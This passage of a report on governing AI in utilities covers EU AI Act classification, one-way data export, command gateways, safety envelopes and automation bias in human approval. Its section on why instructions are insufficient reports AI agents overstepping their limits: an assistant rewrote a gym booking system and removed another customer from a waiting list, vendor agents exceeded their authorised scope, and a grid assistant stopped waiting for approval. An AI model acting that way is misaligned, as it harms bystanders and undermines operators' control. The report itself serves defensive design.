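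Heavy reliance on a plan is not enough to trigger Article 22. Every district in Sierra Leone reported fully following the medicine plan, but a plan like that uses no personal data, so Article 22 would not apply to it in Europe.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties, including human oversight, to systems it classifies as high-risk. The two high-risk categories most relevant here are access to essential services and benefits, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

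The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component must either be meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or endanger people or property if it fails. A program that only improves performance or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A pump scheduler that saves electricity is therefore probably not a safety component if separate controls protect the tank, but it may be one if nothing else keeps the tank from running dry.

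The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples:

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand, with separate safety systems | No |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability, load distribution or shutdowns | Yes |
| Measuring pressure in a water network | Yes |
| Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline, with separate safety systems | No |
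| Prioritising scarce home-care hours for a local authority | Yes |
| Scoring people's credit to determine their access to electricity | Yes |
| Finding people who need preventive care, without affecting who gets it | No |

These examples come from May 2026, before the amendment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

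A system that only gives advice can still be high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved. The size of the organisation may matter more, because under the draft the infrastructure category applies only to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one.

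The infrastructure category concerns physical danger, while the relevant rules on services concern the treatment of individual people. Neither clearly covers a pumping schedule that always gives the same estate weak pressure, which could be unfair without endangering anyone or evaluating any household.

The duties for both categories start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a program in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply with these duties. The GDPR already applies.

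### Four questions for drawing the boundary

The law does not settle every case, so a utility or ministry needs its own test. It could ask four questions:

1. Does the output identify a person or household? An address or a meter number counts, and so does a group so small that neighbours could name its members.
2. Who chose the priorities? It should be a body that the public can hold responsible, and not a vendor who left a default setting in the software.
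3. Can someone reverse the harm before it becomes permanent?
4. Can the people affected appeal to someone who has the power to change the result?

If the output identifies someone and determines what they receive, lose or must do, it is a decision over people, and a person should make it. If it identifies nobody and the other three answers are satisfactory, software can plan the allocation. If any of those three is unsatisfactory, officials should fix the problem, for instance by guaranteeing a minimum supply, or make the allocation themselves.

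| Case | Person identified? | Who chooses the priorities? | Harm reversible? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic supplies | Usually not | Health ministry | Not in a medical emergency | Managers can override the plan, but patients cannot |
| Rotating outages | Not if each circuit serves many homes | Utility or regulator | Usually, but not for someone on a ventilator | Too slow during an outage |
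| Water disconnection | Yes | Water company, within the law | Supply can return, but illness may not be reversible | Possible before the valve closes |
| Household aid | Yes | Government or aid agency | Later food does not undo a month of hunger | Only if the agency provides one |

For clinic supplies, the main weakness is the third answer, because the next delivery may come too late for a woman bleeding after childbirth. Besides guaranteeing a minimum supply, the ministry can hold some packs back for emergency orders. It should also have a person review any delivery that affects only one or two known patients.

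Customers need a way to appeal rotating outages before a shortage begins, because a two-hour outage ends before anyone can hear a complaint. The utility could publish its exemption criteria each year and let customers challenge them.

The answer for outages also depends on the equipment. Some electricity meters have a switch that the company can operate remotely. If a program uses these switches to cut the same 200 MW, its output is a list of addresses, which counts under the test as a decision over people. This program needs stricter control than one that switches whole circuits, even though a household loses two hours either way, because it can target homes much more precisely by payment history or past complaints. A person could approve a fixed rota in advance, so that software does not pick homes during the emergency.

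Water disconnection fails the first question. Software can list unpaid bills, but an employee should find out why a household has not paid before anyone closes the valve. The reason may be a disputed meter reading, a serious illness or a leak that inflated the bill. The draft guidelines do not mention water disconnection, but they define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or credit. A program that scores customers to decide who keeps their water could therefore plausibly be high-risk. The position is clearer for a public authority that uses AI to decide who gets help with a water or energy bill, because the draft names such benefits.

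In household aid, a human check is not always enough to keep a tool out of the high-risk category. The European Commission classifies a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler investigates each one, because a flag can delay or suspend payment. A tool that only translates the application can be exempt.

The same problem arises when an aid agency searches for families who have registered twice. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 registrations are duplicates, and the software finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine registrations. It flags 900 duplicates and 990 genuine registrations. If the agency stops food as soon as the software flags a registration, 990 families may go hungry while they wait for a review. If it continues the food for a month while staff contact everyone flagged, it wastes at most 900 monthly rations.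 That is a much smaller harm, so the agency should continue the food until a person has checked the registration.

### Protecting people the data leave out

One objection to this boundary is that a program without personal data cannot protect people with unusual needs. A two-hour outage that annoys the neighbours could kill a patient at home who depends on a breathing machine with a one-hour battery, but the optimiser would treat that home like any other.

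The simplest answer is to exempt the patient's circuit, but this can lengthen outages for everyone else. In the earlier example, suppose the 1,000 MW is spread evenly over 100 circuits, of which 40 are exempt. If 20 patients live on 20 different non-exempt circuits, exempting those circuits too raises the exempt share to 60 percent and everyone else's outage from two hours to three. Lending each patient a larger battery would keep the outages at two hours. Deciding who gets a battery is a decision over people, and staff who know the patients can make it.

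The utility can also withhold patients' identities from the optimiser. Staff keep the register of patients and enter only a limit for each circuit, such as no outage longer than 45 minutes. The program plans around that limit without being given the reason for it. This protects privacy well on a circuit with a thousand homes, but poorly on one with three.

Either solution depends on a complete register, and some patients will be missing, just as gas sites were in Texas. They may not know that the register exists, or may have come home from hospital last week. Staff can look for gaps by comparing totals between districts. If a district of 50,000 people has three patients on the register and a similar district has 40, the utility should ask doctors and equipment suppliers in the first district to tell their patients about the register.

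A utility may need health data, which EU law protects especially strictly, to find out whether its outage plans harm ill people more than others. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the July 2026 amendment, allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised or artificial data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require anyone to check for bias, and it does not cover the register itself, for which the utility needs a separate legal basis.

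## Technical limits on what the system can change

A water company can require a person to decide every disconnection, but the rule does not protect customers if the billing software can still close the valve on its own. Engineers can enforce such a limit by leaving out a connection, withholding a permission or fitting a device that overrides the software. They can also write the limit into an AI model's instructions, which is easier but much weaker.

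### Why instructions are not enough

An instruction such as "never change a dose without approval" is text that a language model processes along with everything else it reads. The model may misapply the instruction or follow a conflicting one from another source.

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a user had asked an AI assistant to reserve gym classes. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo the removal. A booking system that rejected changes to other customers' entries would have prevented the removal.

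OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests. A utility knows far less about these models than their developers do, so it should not expect instructions alone to work better. The assistant on the Greek grid model likewise stopped waiting for approval once Mylonas and colleagues removed its control program.

Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises organisations to introduce AI agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. In joint guidance, it and other agencies also advise keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

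### Sending data out without letting commands in

An advisory system needs readings from the control network but does not need to send anything back. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and eight partner agencies therefore prefer "push-based" designs, in which a computer inside the control network sends copies of the readings to a server outside it for the AI to use. If the AI logged in to fetch the readings, the utility would have to keep a permanent route into the network open. For data that continue to the business network, the guidance recommends one-way transfer through a storage area that staff can audit.

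A data diode uses hardware to enforce one-way data flow. An optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so no software fault can send a command back through the diode.

In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which sets a looser rule that all connections should start from inside the control network. This removes openings that outsiders could try, but an ordinary connection still lets replies in, just as a web browser receives a page after requesting it. A utility that wants data to travel only outward has to block the replies too.

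With one-way export, the AI cannot send its advice back to the control system, so an operator has to act on it. For the pump that fills the hill tank, the AI would show its plan on a separate screen, and the operator would start the pump from the usual controls. The wiring keeps the system advisory, so a software update cannot give it control of the pump.

If a system needs to search an archive directly, the utility can give it a read-only account, which can look up readings but not change them. Older controllers may not support modern ways of checking who is connecting, so the utility can put a gateway in front of them that passes requests for readings and blocks everything else. Even read-only access can do harm if it covers too much, because network diagrams and equipment lists are valuable to attackers. A pump scheduler, for example, needs tank levels and flows but not the plant's wiring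 diagrams.

### Checking each command

If a utility lets software act, a separate program or device should check every command before it reaches the equipment. Suppose a program at a waterworks asks to change the dose of disinfectant. The checks could run like this:

1. The gateway confirms that the request came from the dosing program's own account.
2. It looks for the action on a list of permitted ones. The list contains "set the disinfectant dose" and nothing else, so a request to change an alarm limit fails.
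3. If the action needs approval, the gateway checks that an operator approved this particular dose and that the approval has not expired.
4. The safety envelope limits the dose.
5. The gateway records the request, the result and the time.

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because engineers cannot foresee every harmful command. The program also needs its own credentials. If it used an operator's account, it would have all the operator's permissions, and the log would show the operator's name beside its actions. CISA and its partners ask that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines.

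Approvals should expire because conditions change. An operator might approve a higher dose at two in the afternoon, when the river is muddy, and a network fault might delay the command until six, when the water is clear. If the approval lapses after 15 minutes, the gateway rejects the late command and the program must request a new approval.

Logs help staff find out what happened after a harmful action, though they cannot stop one. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in power grids and other engineering fields, includes tamper-evident logs among the requirements for accountability. One way to build such a log is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later code to hide the change. Even then, a copy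 of the log on a separate computer would reveal the alteration.

### How the safety envelope works

The safety envelope replaces a requested setting with the nearest permitted one and raises an alarm. It needs a lowest and a highest setting, $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$, and a largest change per hour, $\Delta$. If the dose is $d$ at the start of the hour and the program requests $r$, the new dose is:

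$$d_{\text{new}}=\min\bigl(\max(r,\ d_{\min},\ d-\Delta),\ d_{\max},\ d+\Delta\bigr)$$

Suppose the dose is 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L), the permitted range is 0.5 to 2.0, and the dose may change by at most 0.2 an hour. The program sends a command for 3.0. The range alone would allow 2.0, but the hourly limit allows only 1.7, so the pump is set to 1.7 and an alarm alerts the operator.

| Current dose | Request | Permitted this hour | New dose | Alarm? |
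|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |

If the program keeps requesting 3.0 every hour, the dose goes to 1.7, then 1.9, then 2.0. The operator has two hours after the first alarm before the dose reaches its maximum.

That protection is lost if engineers apply the limit to each request instead of each hour. A program that recalculates every five minutes could then raise the dose from 1.5 to 2.0 in ten minutes without breaking the rule. The limiter has to compare each request with all the doses from the past hour. It also has to run outside the AI system, and the AI's account must not be able to change the limits.

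The envelope cannot prevent harmful settings within its range. Suppose the water needs a dose of 1.5 mg/L and a faulty program lowers the dose by 0.2 mg/L every hour. After five changes the dose is 0.5 mg/L, and no alarm has sounded. A sensor that drifts and reads too high can cause this, because each cut then looks reasonable. A second sensor of a different type can reveal the error. The envelope can also allow dangerous combinations of settings. For example, closing a valve may be safe when a pump is off but dangerous when it is running at full speed.

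The limits can also block a necessary change. If contaminated water arrives and the dose has to rise by 0.5 at once, a limit of 0.2 an hour delays the full correction by two hours. Engineers could allow faster increases than decreases, or let an operator override the hourly limit from a separate account. For some equipment, replacing a request with the nearest allowed setting makes no sense. A pump may have to be either off or above a minimum speed, so the device should reject a request for a speed in between and leave the pump as it is.

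### Protection that does not depend on the AI

The envelope is usually software, which can also fail, so a separate protective device should have its own sensor and its own means of stopping the equipment. Relief valves that open at a set pressure and relays on power lines work this way. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

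The size of the equipment can also limit the harm. If a dosing pump can deliver at most 2.5 kilograms an hour into a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, no command can raise the dose above 2.5 mg/L. But if the flow drops to 500 cubic metres an hour, the same pump could reach 5 mg/L, so the works also needs a flow switch that stops the pump when the flow gets too low.

A protective device reduces risk more when it fails independently of the software. If the software requests a dangerous dose once in ten years and an independent device fails on one such occasion in 100, a dangerous dose gets through about once in 1,000 years. But if both rely on one sensor, the false reading that causes the request can also disable the protection, and a dangerous dose could get through close to once in ten years.

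Sharing a controller creates a similar weakness. According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), attackers have disabled shutdown and alarm functions in US infrastructure and altered operators' displays, creating unsafe conditions without the operators' knowledge. These attacks would not have stopped a mechanical relief valve from opening.

### The 2025 guidance on active control

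One-way export is enough for software that only gives advice, but software that adjusts equipment needs a route for its commands. The December 2025 guidance advises limiting how much AI does this without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI does change the control settings, utilities should add points where a person steps in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor. Recommendations from a passive system can go through the utility's existing procedure for approving changes.

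Under the guidance, utilities should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. It gives no numbers, since these depend on the equipment. A waterworks might compare the disinfectant level that the program predicts with the level that a separate sensor measures. If they differ by more than 0.2 mg/L for two hours, or readings stop for 15 minutes, a conventional controller would take over and dose in proportion to the flow. Tighter thresholds would cut off a failing model sooner but cause more unnecessary switches. A person should decide when to turn the AI back on, or the works could keep switching between the AI and the controller.

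The conventional controller has to be ready to take over from the AI. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a planning guide for grid companies from Idaho National Laboratory, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping traditional controls active as a backup and ask whether operators can take over without restarting the system. CISA and its partners want utilities' emergency plans to include ways to bypass or replace the AI. They also advise utilities to test AI away from live equipment first, and to ask vendors whether a product works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch off its AI features.

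A more basic recommendation is to check whether an established technology would do the job before buying AI. At the Pembury works, a simple flow-based controller would have done the job, but the works lacked one.

### Binding rules and adoption

CISA and its partners call their guidance voluntary, and NCSC describes its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. But grid companies in North America must follow the NERC CIP security standards. Jones and colleagues refer utilities to these standards on network boundaries, monitoring and suppliers. The standards are general security rules and do not prescribe a safety envelope for an AI's commands. In the EU, the AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

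US water utilities have had fewer obligations. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*.

It is unclear how many utilities follow the guidance on AI, but many have not taken far simpler precautions. In July 2026 CISA saw attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). The targets included organisations with mature security programmes (WaterISAC, *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*, 2026). Al-Refai and colleagues find a related gap in research on AI agents, which makes limited use of mathematical proofs that an agent will behave safely and of monitoring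 while it runs.

### New connections and attackers

AI also reduces the time and skill attackers need to exploit existing weaknesses, experts told Sabin. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated tools against industrial controllers, and called this "an active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The summer's attacks did limited damage. Some towns lost water pressure or issued boil-water notices as a precaution, and some utilities had to run equipment by hand for long periods.

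The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, and three produced complete plans in about 90 percent of attempts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The result is hard to check because Frenos did not name the models, and a plan does not guarantee a successful attack. But the company used a fairly simple setup, so better tools might raise the success rate.

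Connecting an AI system to a utility's pumps gives attackers another possible way in, so the utility should choose the system's permissions assuming that an attacker may one day control the system's account. With the limits in the dosing example, the attacker could slowly change the dose between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L, which could still harm people, but could not disable the alarms or start other equipment.

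### The cost of isolation

Isolating a control network makes AI less useful when the isolation delays data or commands. If the network exports readings every 15 minutes and a tank drains at 180 cubic metres an hour, the AI's figure for the water in the tank can be 45 cubic metres too high. That error hardly matters for an overnight pump schedule, because a utility that wants at least 800 cubic metres in reserve can plan for 845.

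Chemical dosing tolerates less delay. If a storm muddies the incoming water within ten minutes, a reading from 15 minutes ago still shows clear water. A data diode can export readings within seconds, but an operator then has to enter each new dose by hand. At Hwaseong, where the software recalculates every one to five minutes, an operator would have to check the dose at least 12 times an hour. The works would probably have to adjust doses less often and lose some of the savings in chemicals.

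One alternative is to run a small model inside the control network, where it can react quickly without an outside connection. Updates take longer, because staff have to test each new version and bring it in through a controlled transfer. After a wildfire changes the river, a model trained on earlier data might keep giving poor doses for weeks. An advisory system outside the network is easier to update because it works only with copies of the data.

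A utility can estimate the cost of delayed readings before it decides whether to use a live connection. It can run the model on last year's records, once with current readings and once with readings 15 minutes or an hour old, and compare the results. If an hour's delay adds only 1 percent to the electricity bill, a live connection is hard to justify.

Small utilities may lose the most from isolation, because they often depend on a vendor's engineers to maintain the software remotely. NCSC recommends routing remote access through an intermediary computer that monitors it, and opening the connection only when needed. A town with one part-time operator would still need someone available to open it.

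## Whether human approval is a real check

A gateway can hold a command until an operator presses "approve", but it cannot make the operator check the command first. If operators approve everything, the software is in effect making the decisions, and the approval step only delays them and records a person's name in the log.

### What an operator needs in order to decide

An operator who must check 200 software recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, with no time left for alarms, phone calls or breaks. Real workloads can come close to this. Reviewers at the California ISO spent a combined 40 hours or so a day on more than 700 outage requests, which is less than three and a half minutes each.

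The operator also needs information that does not come from the AI, such as a laboratory sample. If the operator's screen shows only the faulty sensor reading that misled the dosing model, the operator has no reason to doubt the dose.

A competent operator can work out a reasonable dose or switching plan unaided and knows what mistakes the software tends to make. Those skills can fade if the operator only approves the software's plans.

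Operators need the authority to refuse without finding a manager first, and the service has to keep running safely when they do.

Finally, refusing must not be harder or riskier for the operator than approving. Even a little extra effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. The same problem arises in a control room if operators can approve a plan with one click but must fill in a form to refuse it. The pressure to approve is stronger still if managers reward staff for following the plan, or blame them for refusals that turn out badly but not for approvals that do.

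### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An operator who approves a wrong dose makes the first kind of mistake, and an engineer who stops inspecting power lines that the detector did not flag makes the second.

Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

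Doctors did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 38 intensive-care doctors each examined six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of two treatments and then saw an AI recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were for dangerously high or low doses. The researchers wrote all six recommendations, so no real AI was involved.

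The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. But they would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe ones. They had no time pressure, and the researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient, nearly three times as long as the operator in the example has for each recommendation. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which may have made them easier to spot. Eye-tracking showed that the doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations but did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate them.

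People may accept less dramatic errors more readily. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine recruited online workers with little reason to check carefully, and the evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks. This is somewhat reassuring for utilities, whose operators know the equipment and care about the outcome.

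People can also trust advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Time pressure has no consistent effect on automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that the effect may depend on the task.

Control-room experiments are closer to a utility's work. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI assistant that detected faults early and listed the steps to fix them. In the two simpler scenarios, this group recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. In the third scenario, which set off a flood of alarms, the assistant made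 almost no measurable difference.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) covers 47 participants in what appears to be the same experiment. The AI group responded faster and reported less workload, but was less aware of the situation. It also looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the written procedures. Overall performance was better without AI, which conflicts with the later analysis, possibly in part because the 2024 paper averaged the three scenarios while Amazu and colleagues compared them separately. Neither paper tested how operators respond to wrong advice, so the best evidence on that question still comes from medicine.

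### When approval adds errors

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers correct half of those but also wrongly replace 3 percent of the 980 good ones. Ten of the original errors remain and reviewers add about 29, so the error rate rises from 2 percent without review to 3.94 percent with it.

In general, if $e$ is the share of advice that is wrong, $c$ the share of wrong advice that reviewers correct and $w$ the share of good advice that they wrongly replace, the error rate after review is:

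$$e_{\text{new}} = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

The table uses the same reviewers throughout.

| Wrong advice without review | Errors after review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.2% | More than six times as many errors |
| 2% | 3.9% | Nearly twice as many |
| 5.7% | 5.7% | None |
| 10% | 7.7% | About a quarter fewer |
| 20% | 12.4% | More than a third fewer |

Reviewers who improve the results of a mediocre program can therefore worsen the results of a better one. They may not notice, because they will remember the 10 errors they corrected, while the 29 they introduced will seem to them like ordinary professional judgement.

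Research on human–AI teams supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

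The result depended on which of the two was better. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows both effects with the same set-up:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
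| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Most of those experiments predate today's generative models, but later evidence is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents carried out this review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also varied widely between experiments, so results in a particular control room can't be predicted from the average.

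### When review helps

The calculation above gives every error equal weight, but some errors do much more harm than others. If approving a bad recommendation does more than about three times the harm of refusing a good one, the reviewers in the example are worth having even though they increase the number of errors.

The doctors in Festor's study refused good advice much more often, so their review is justified only if the difference in harm between an unsafe dose and a needless stop is larger. If 2 percent of recommendations were unsafe, their review would cut the number of unsafe doses per 1,000 patients from 20 to about 3, but it would also stop 284 safe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe dose is more than 17 times as harmful as a needless stop, which is plausible for a drug that can kill a patient but not for a pump schedule that wastes a few euros.

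Review also helps when the operator has information that the software lacks. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations are wrong because a repair crew closed a valve that morning and nobody updated the database. If the operator refuses those 10 and approves the rest, the error rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. This operator catches half the errors, like the reviewers in the first example, but does not replace any good recommendations.

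In the third case, reviewers are good at telling good advice from bad. If they catch half the errors and wrongly replace only 0.5 percent of good advice, the error rate falls to about 1.5 percent. In Baek and colleagues' inventory game, people who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision did better than the AI alone, so some reviewers can improve on good software.

Another reason to involve a person is that a household facing disconnection needs someone to appeal to, even if the software rarely makes mistakes.

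### How Google moved from advice to control

In 2016, Google began using an AI system that recommended how to run the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in its data centres. Managers decided whether to follow the advice, and the energy used for cooling fell by around 40 percent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). By August 2018, the software controlled the cooling directly at several data centres.

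The main reason was the work involved. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators found the recommendations useful but said carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The new system chooses settings every five minutes, so an operator who had to approve each set would make 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift.

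Google's software discards low-confidence actions and checks the others against safety rules that operators have set. The local control system then checks those actions again. Operators can turn off the AI at any time, and conventional controls then take over. This is the fourth level on the scale in the first section, at which the software acts within limits unless someone stops it.

Direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent after nine months. Google had restricted the software to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. The 30 percent is not clearly comparable with the earlier 40 percent, so these figures do not show whether advice or direct control saves more energy.

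Infrastructure operators face similar pressure when decisions are frequent. Swissgrid's Optimizer became an autopilot after staff had little time for its advice, and staff at the Hwaseong waterworks would have to approve a decision every few minutes. The pressure is much weaker when an official approves a medicine plan once a quarter, or when operators choose a grid plan the evening before.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. Poor cooling mainly affects Google's own equipment, and temperature sensors can reveal it quickly. A wrong chemical dose can reach homes before a laboratory test detects it. A waterworks may therefore have as strong a practical reason as Google to stop approving each command, but a weaker safety case for doing so. Pump scheduling is closer to Google's situation if separate controls keep enough water in the tank.

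### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or ignore or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

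Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not generally require a person to approve every output. Its strictest rule applies to some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, and normally requires two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover competence and authority well, but they do not set a minimum time per decision, require a separate source of information, or expressly protect staff who refuse advice. A waterworks could give a trained operator a stop button but only 2.4 minutes to review each recommendation. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective, but the Act does not specify how many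 errors an effective overseer must catch.

For decisions over people, the SCHUFA ruling gives organisations another reason to make sure that staff can and do refuse.

### Making approval more effective

A utility can ask operators for their own plan before showing them the AI's. This makes them look at the evidence first, and any large difference between the two plans shows them where to investigate. All the doctors in Festor's study worked this way, so the study cannot show how much it helped. This practice takes the most time of any remedy here, so it suits a few important decisions a day rather than 200.

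Showing several alternatives, as GridOptions does, takes less time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that giving evidence for and against each option reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust, but they do not report a test of this claim. Explaining a single recommendation has less consistent support. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, though Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. The doctors in Festor's study spent no more time looking at the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

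To measure whether operators notice bad advice, the utility can occasionally insert a wrong recommendation, which the gateway blocks from reaching the equipment even if the operator approves it. If an operator rejects 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. The utility should therefore combine results from several months or operators. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since an absurd dose is too easy to spot. Staff should know that tests take place, and managers should use the results to improve training and screens rather than to punish people.

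Tracking refusals takes less effort, but the results are harder to interpret. If operators approve 1,000 recommendations in a row from a program that is wrong 2 percent of the time, they have probably approved about 20 errors. The full adherence in Sierra Leone should be examined more closely for the same reason. A reasonable number of refusals is also weak evidence that review works. The reviewers in the first calculation refuse about 39 recommendations per 1,000, but only 10 of those refusals are right. The utility therefore needs to find out what would have happened if the operator had approved, for instance by simulating the refused pump schedule. It can then use these results, together with those from planted errors, to calculate whether review reduces errors.

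The utility can also record what operators look at before they decide. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a US national laboratory's training programme for grid operators, which compares the displays they open after an event with an ideal list. The score is the number of correct displays opened divided by the total of correct, unnecessary and missing ones. If the list has five displays and an operator opens four of them plus one unnecessary one, the score is 4/6, or 67 percent. A utility could use the same method to find operators who approve advice without opening the relevant readings. In the programme's AI training, operators also study examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, to learn where it tends to fail. Fallon does not report whether this improves their decisions.

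A busy control room would probably benefit most from requiring human approval only for consequential actions. If only 10 of the 200 recommendations need approval, the operator can spend seven minutes on each and finish in 70 minutes. The system can carry out the other 190 automatically within set safety limits, and staff can check a sample afterwards. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it could not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

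Human approval makes the most sense for decisions over people, actions that are hard to reverse, changes outside the normal range, and cases where two sensors disagree. Fixed rules outside the AI should select these cases, because a model that misjudges a situation may also misjudge how serious it is.

The software therefore no longer only advises on the other 190 actions. A utility that wants it only to advise can ask for fewer, larger recommendations. An operator can check one pumping plan for the whole night much more carefully than a new command every five minutes, though pumping will adjust more slowly when demand changes.

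## Keeping manual operation possible

An operator can refuse a program's advice only if the service can run without it. A utility may also lose the AI without warning, because the program fails, the internet connection goes down or attackers get into the control network. The amount of work staff then have to do by hand depends on which systems still work.

### Four stages of fallback

| Stage | What runs the equipment | Staff | Spares and access | Information |
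|---|---|---|---|---|
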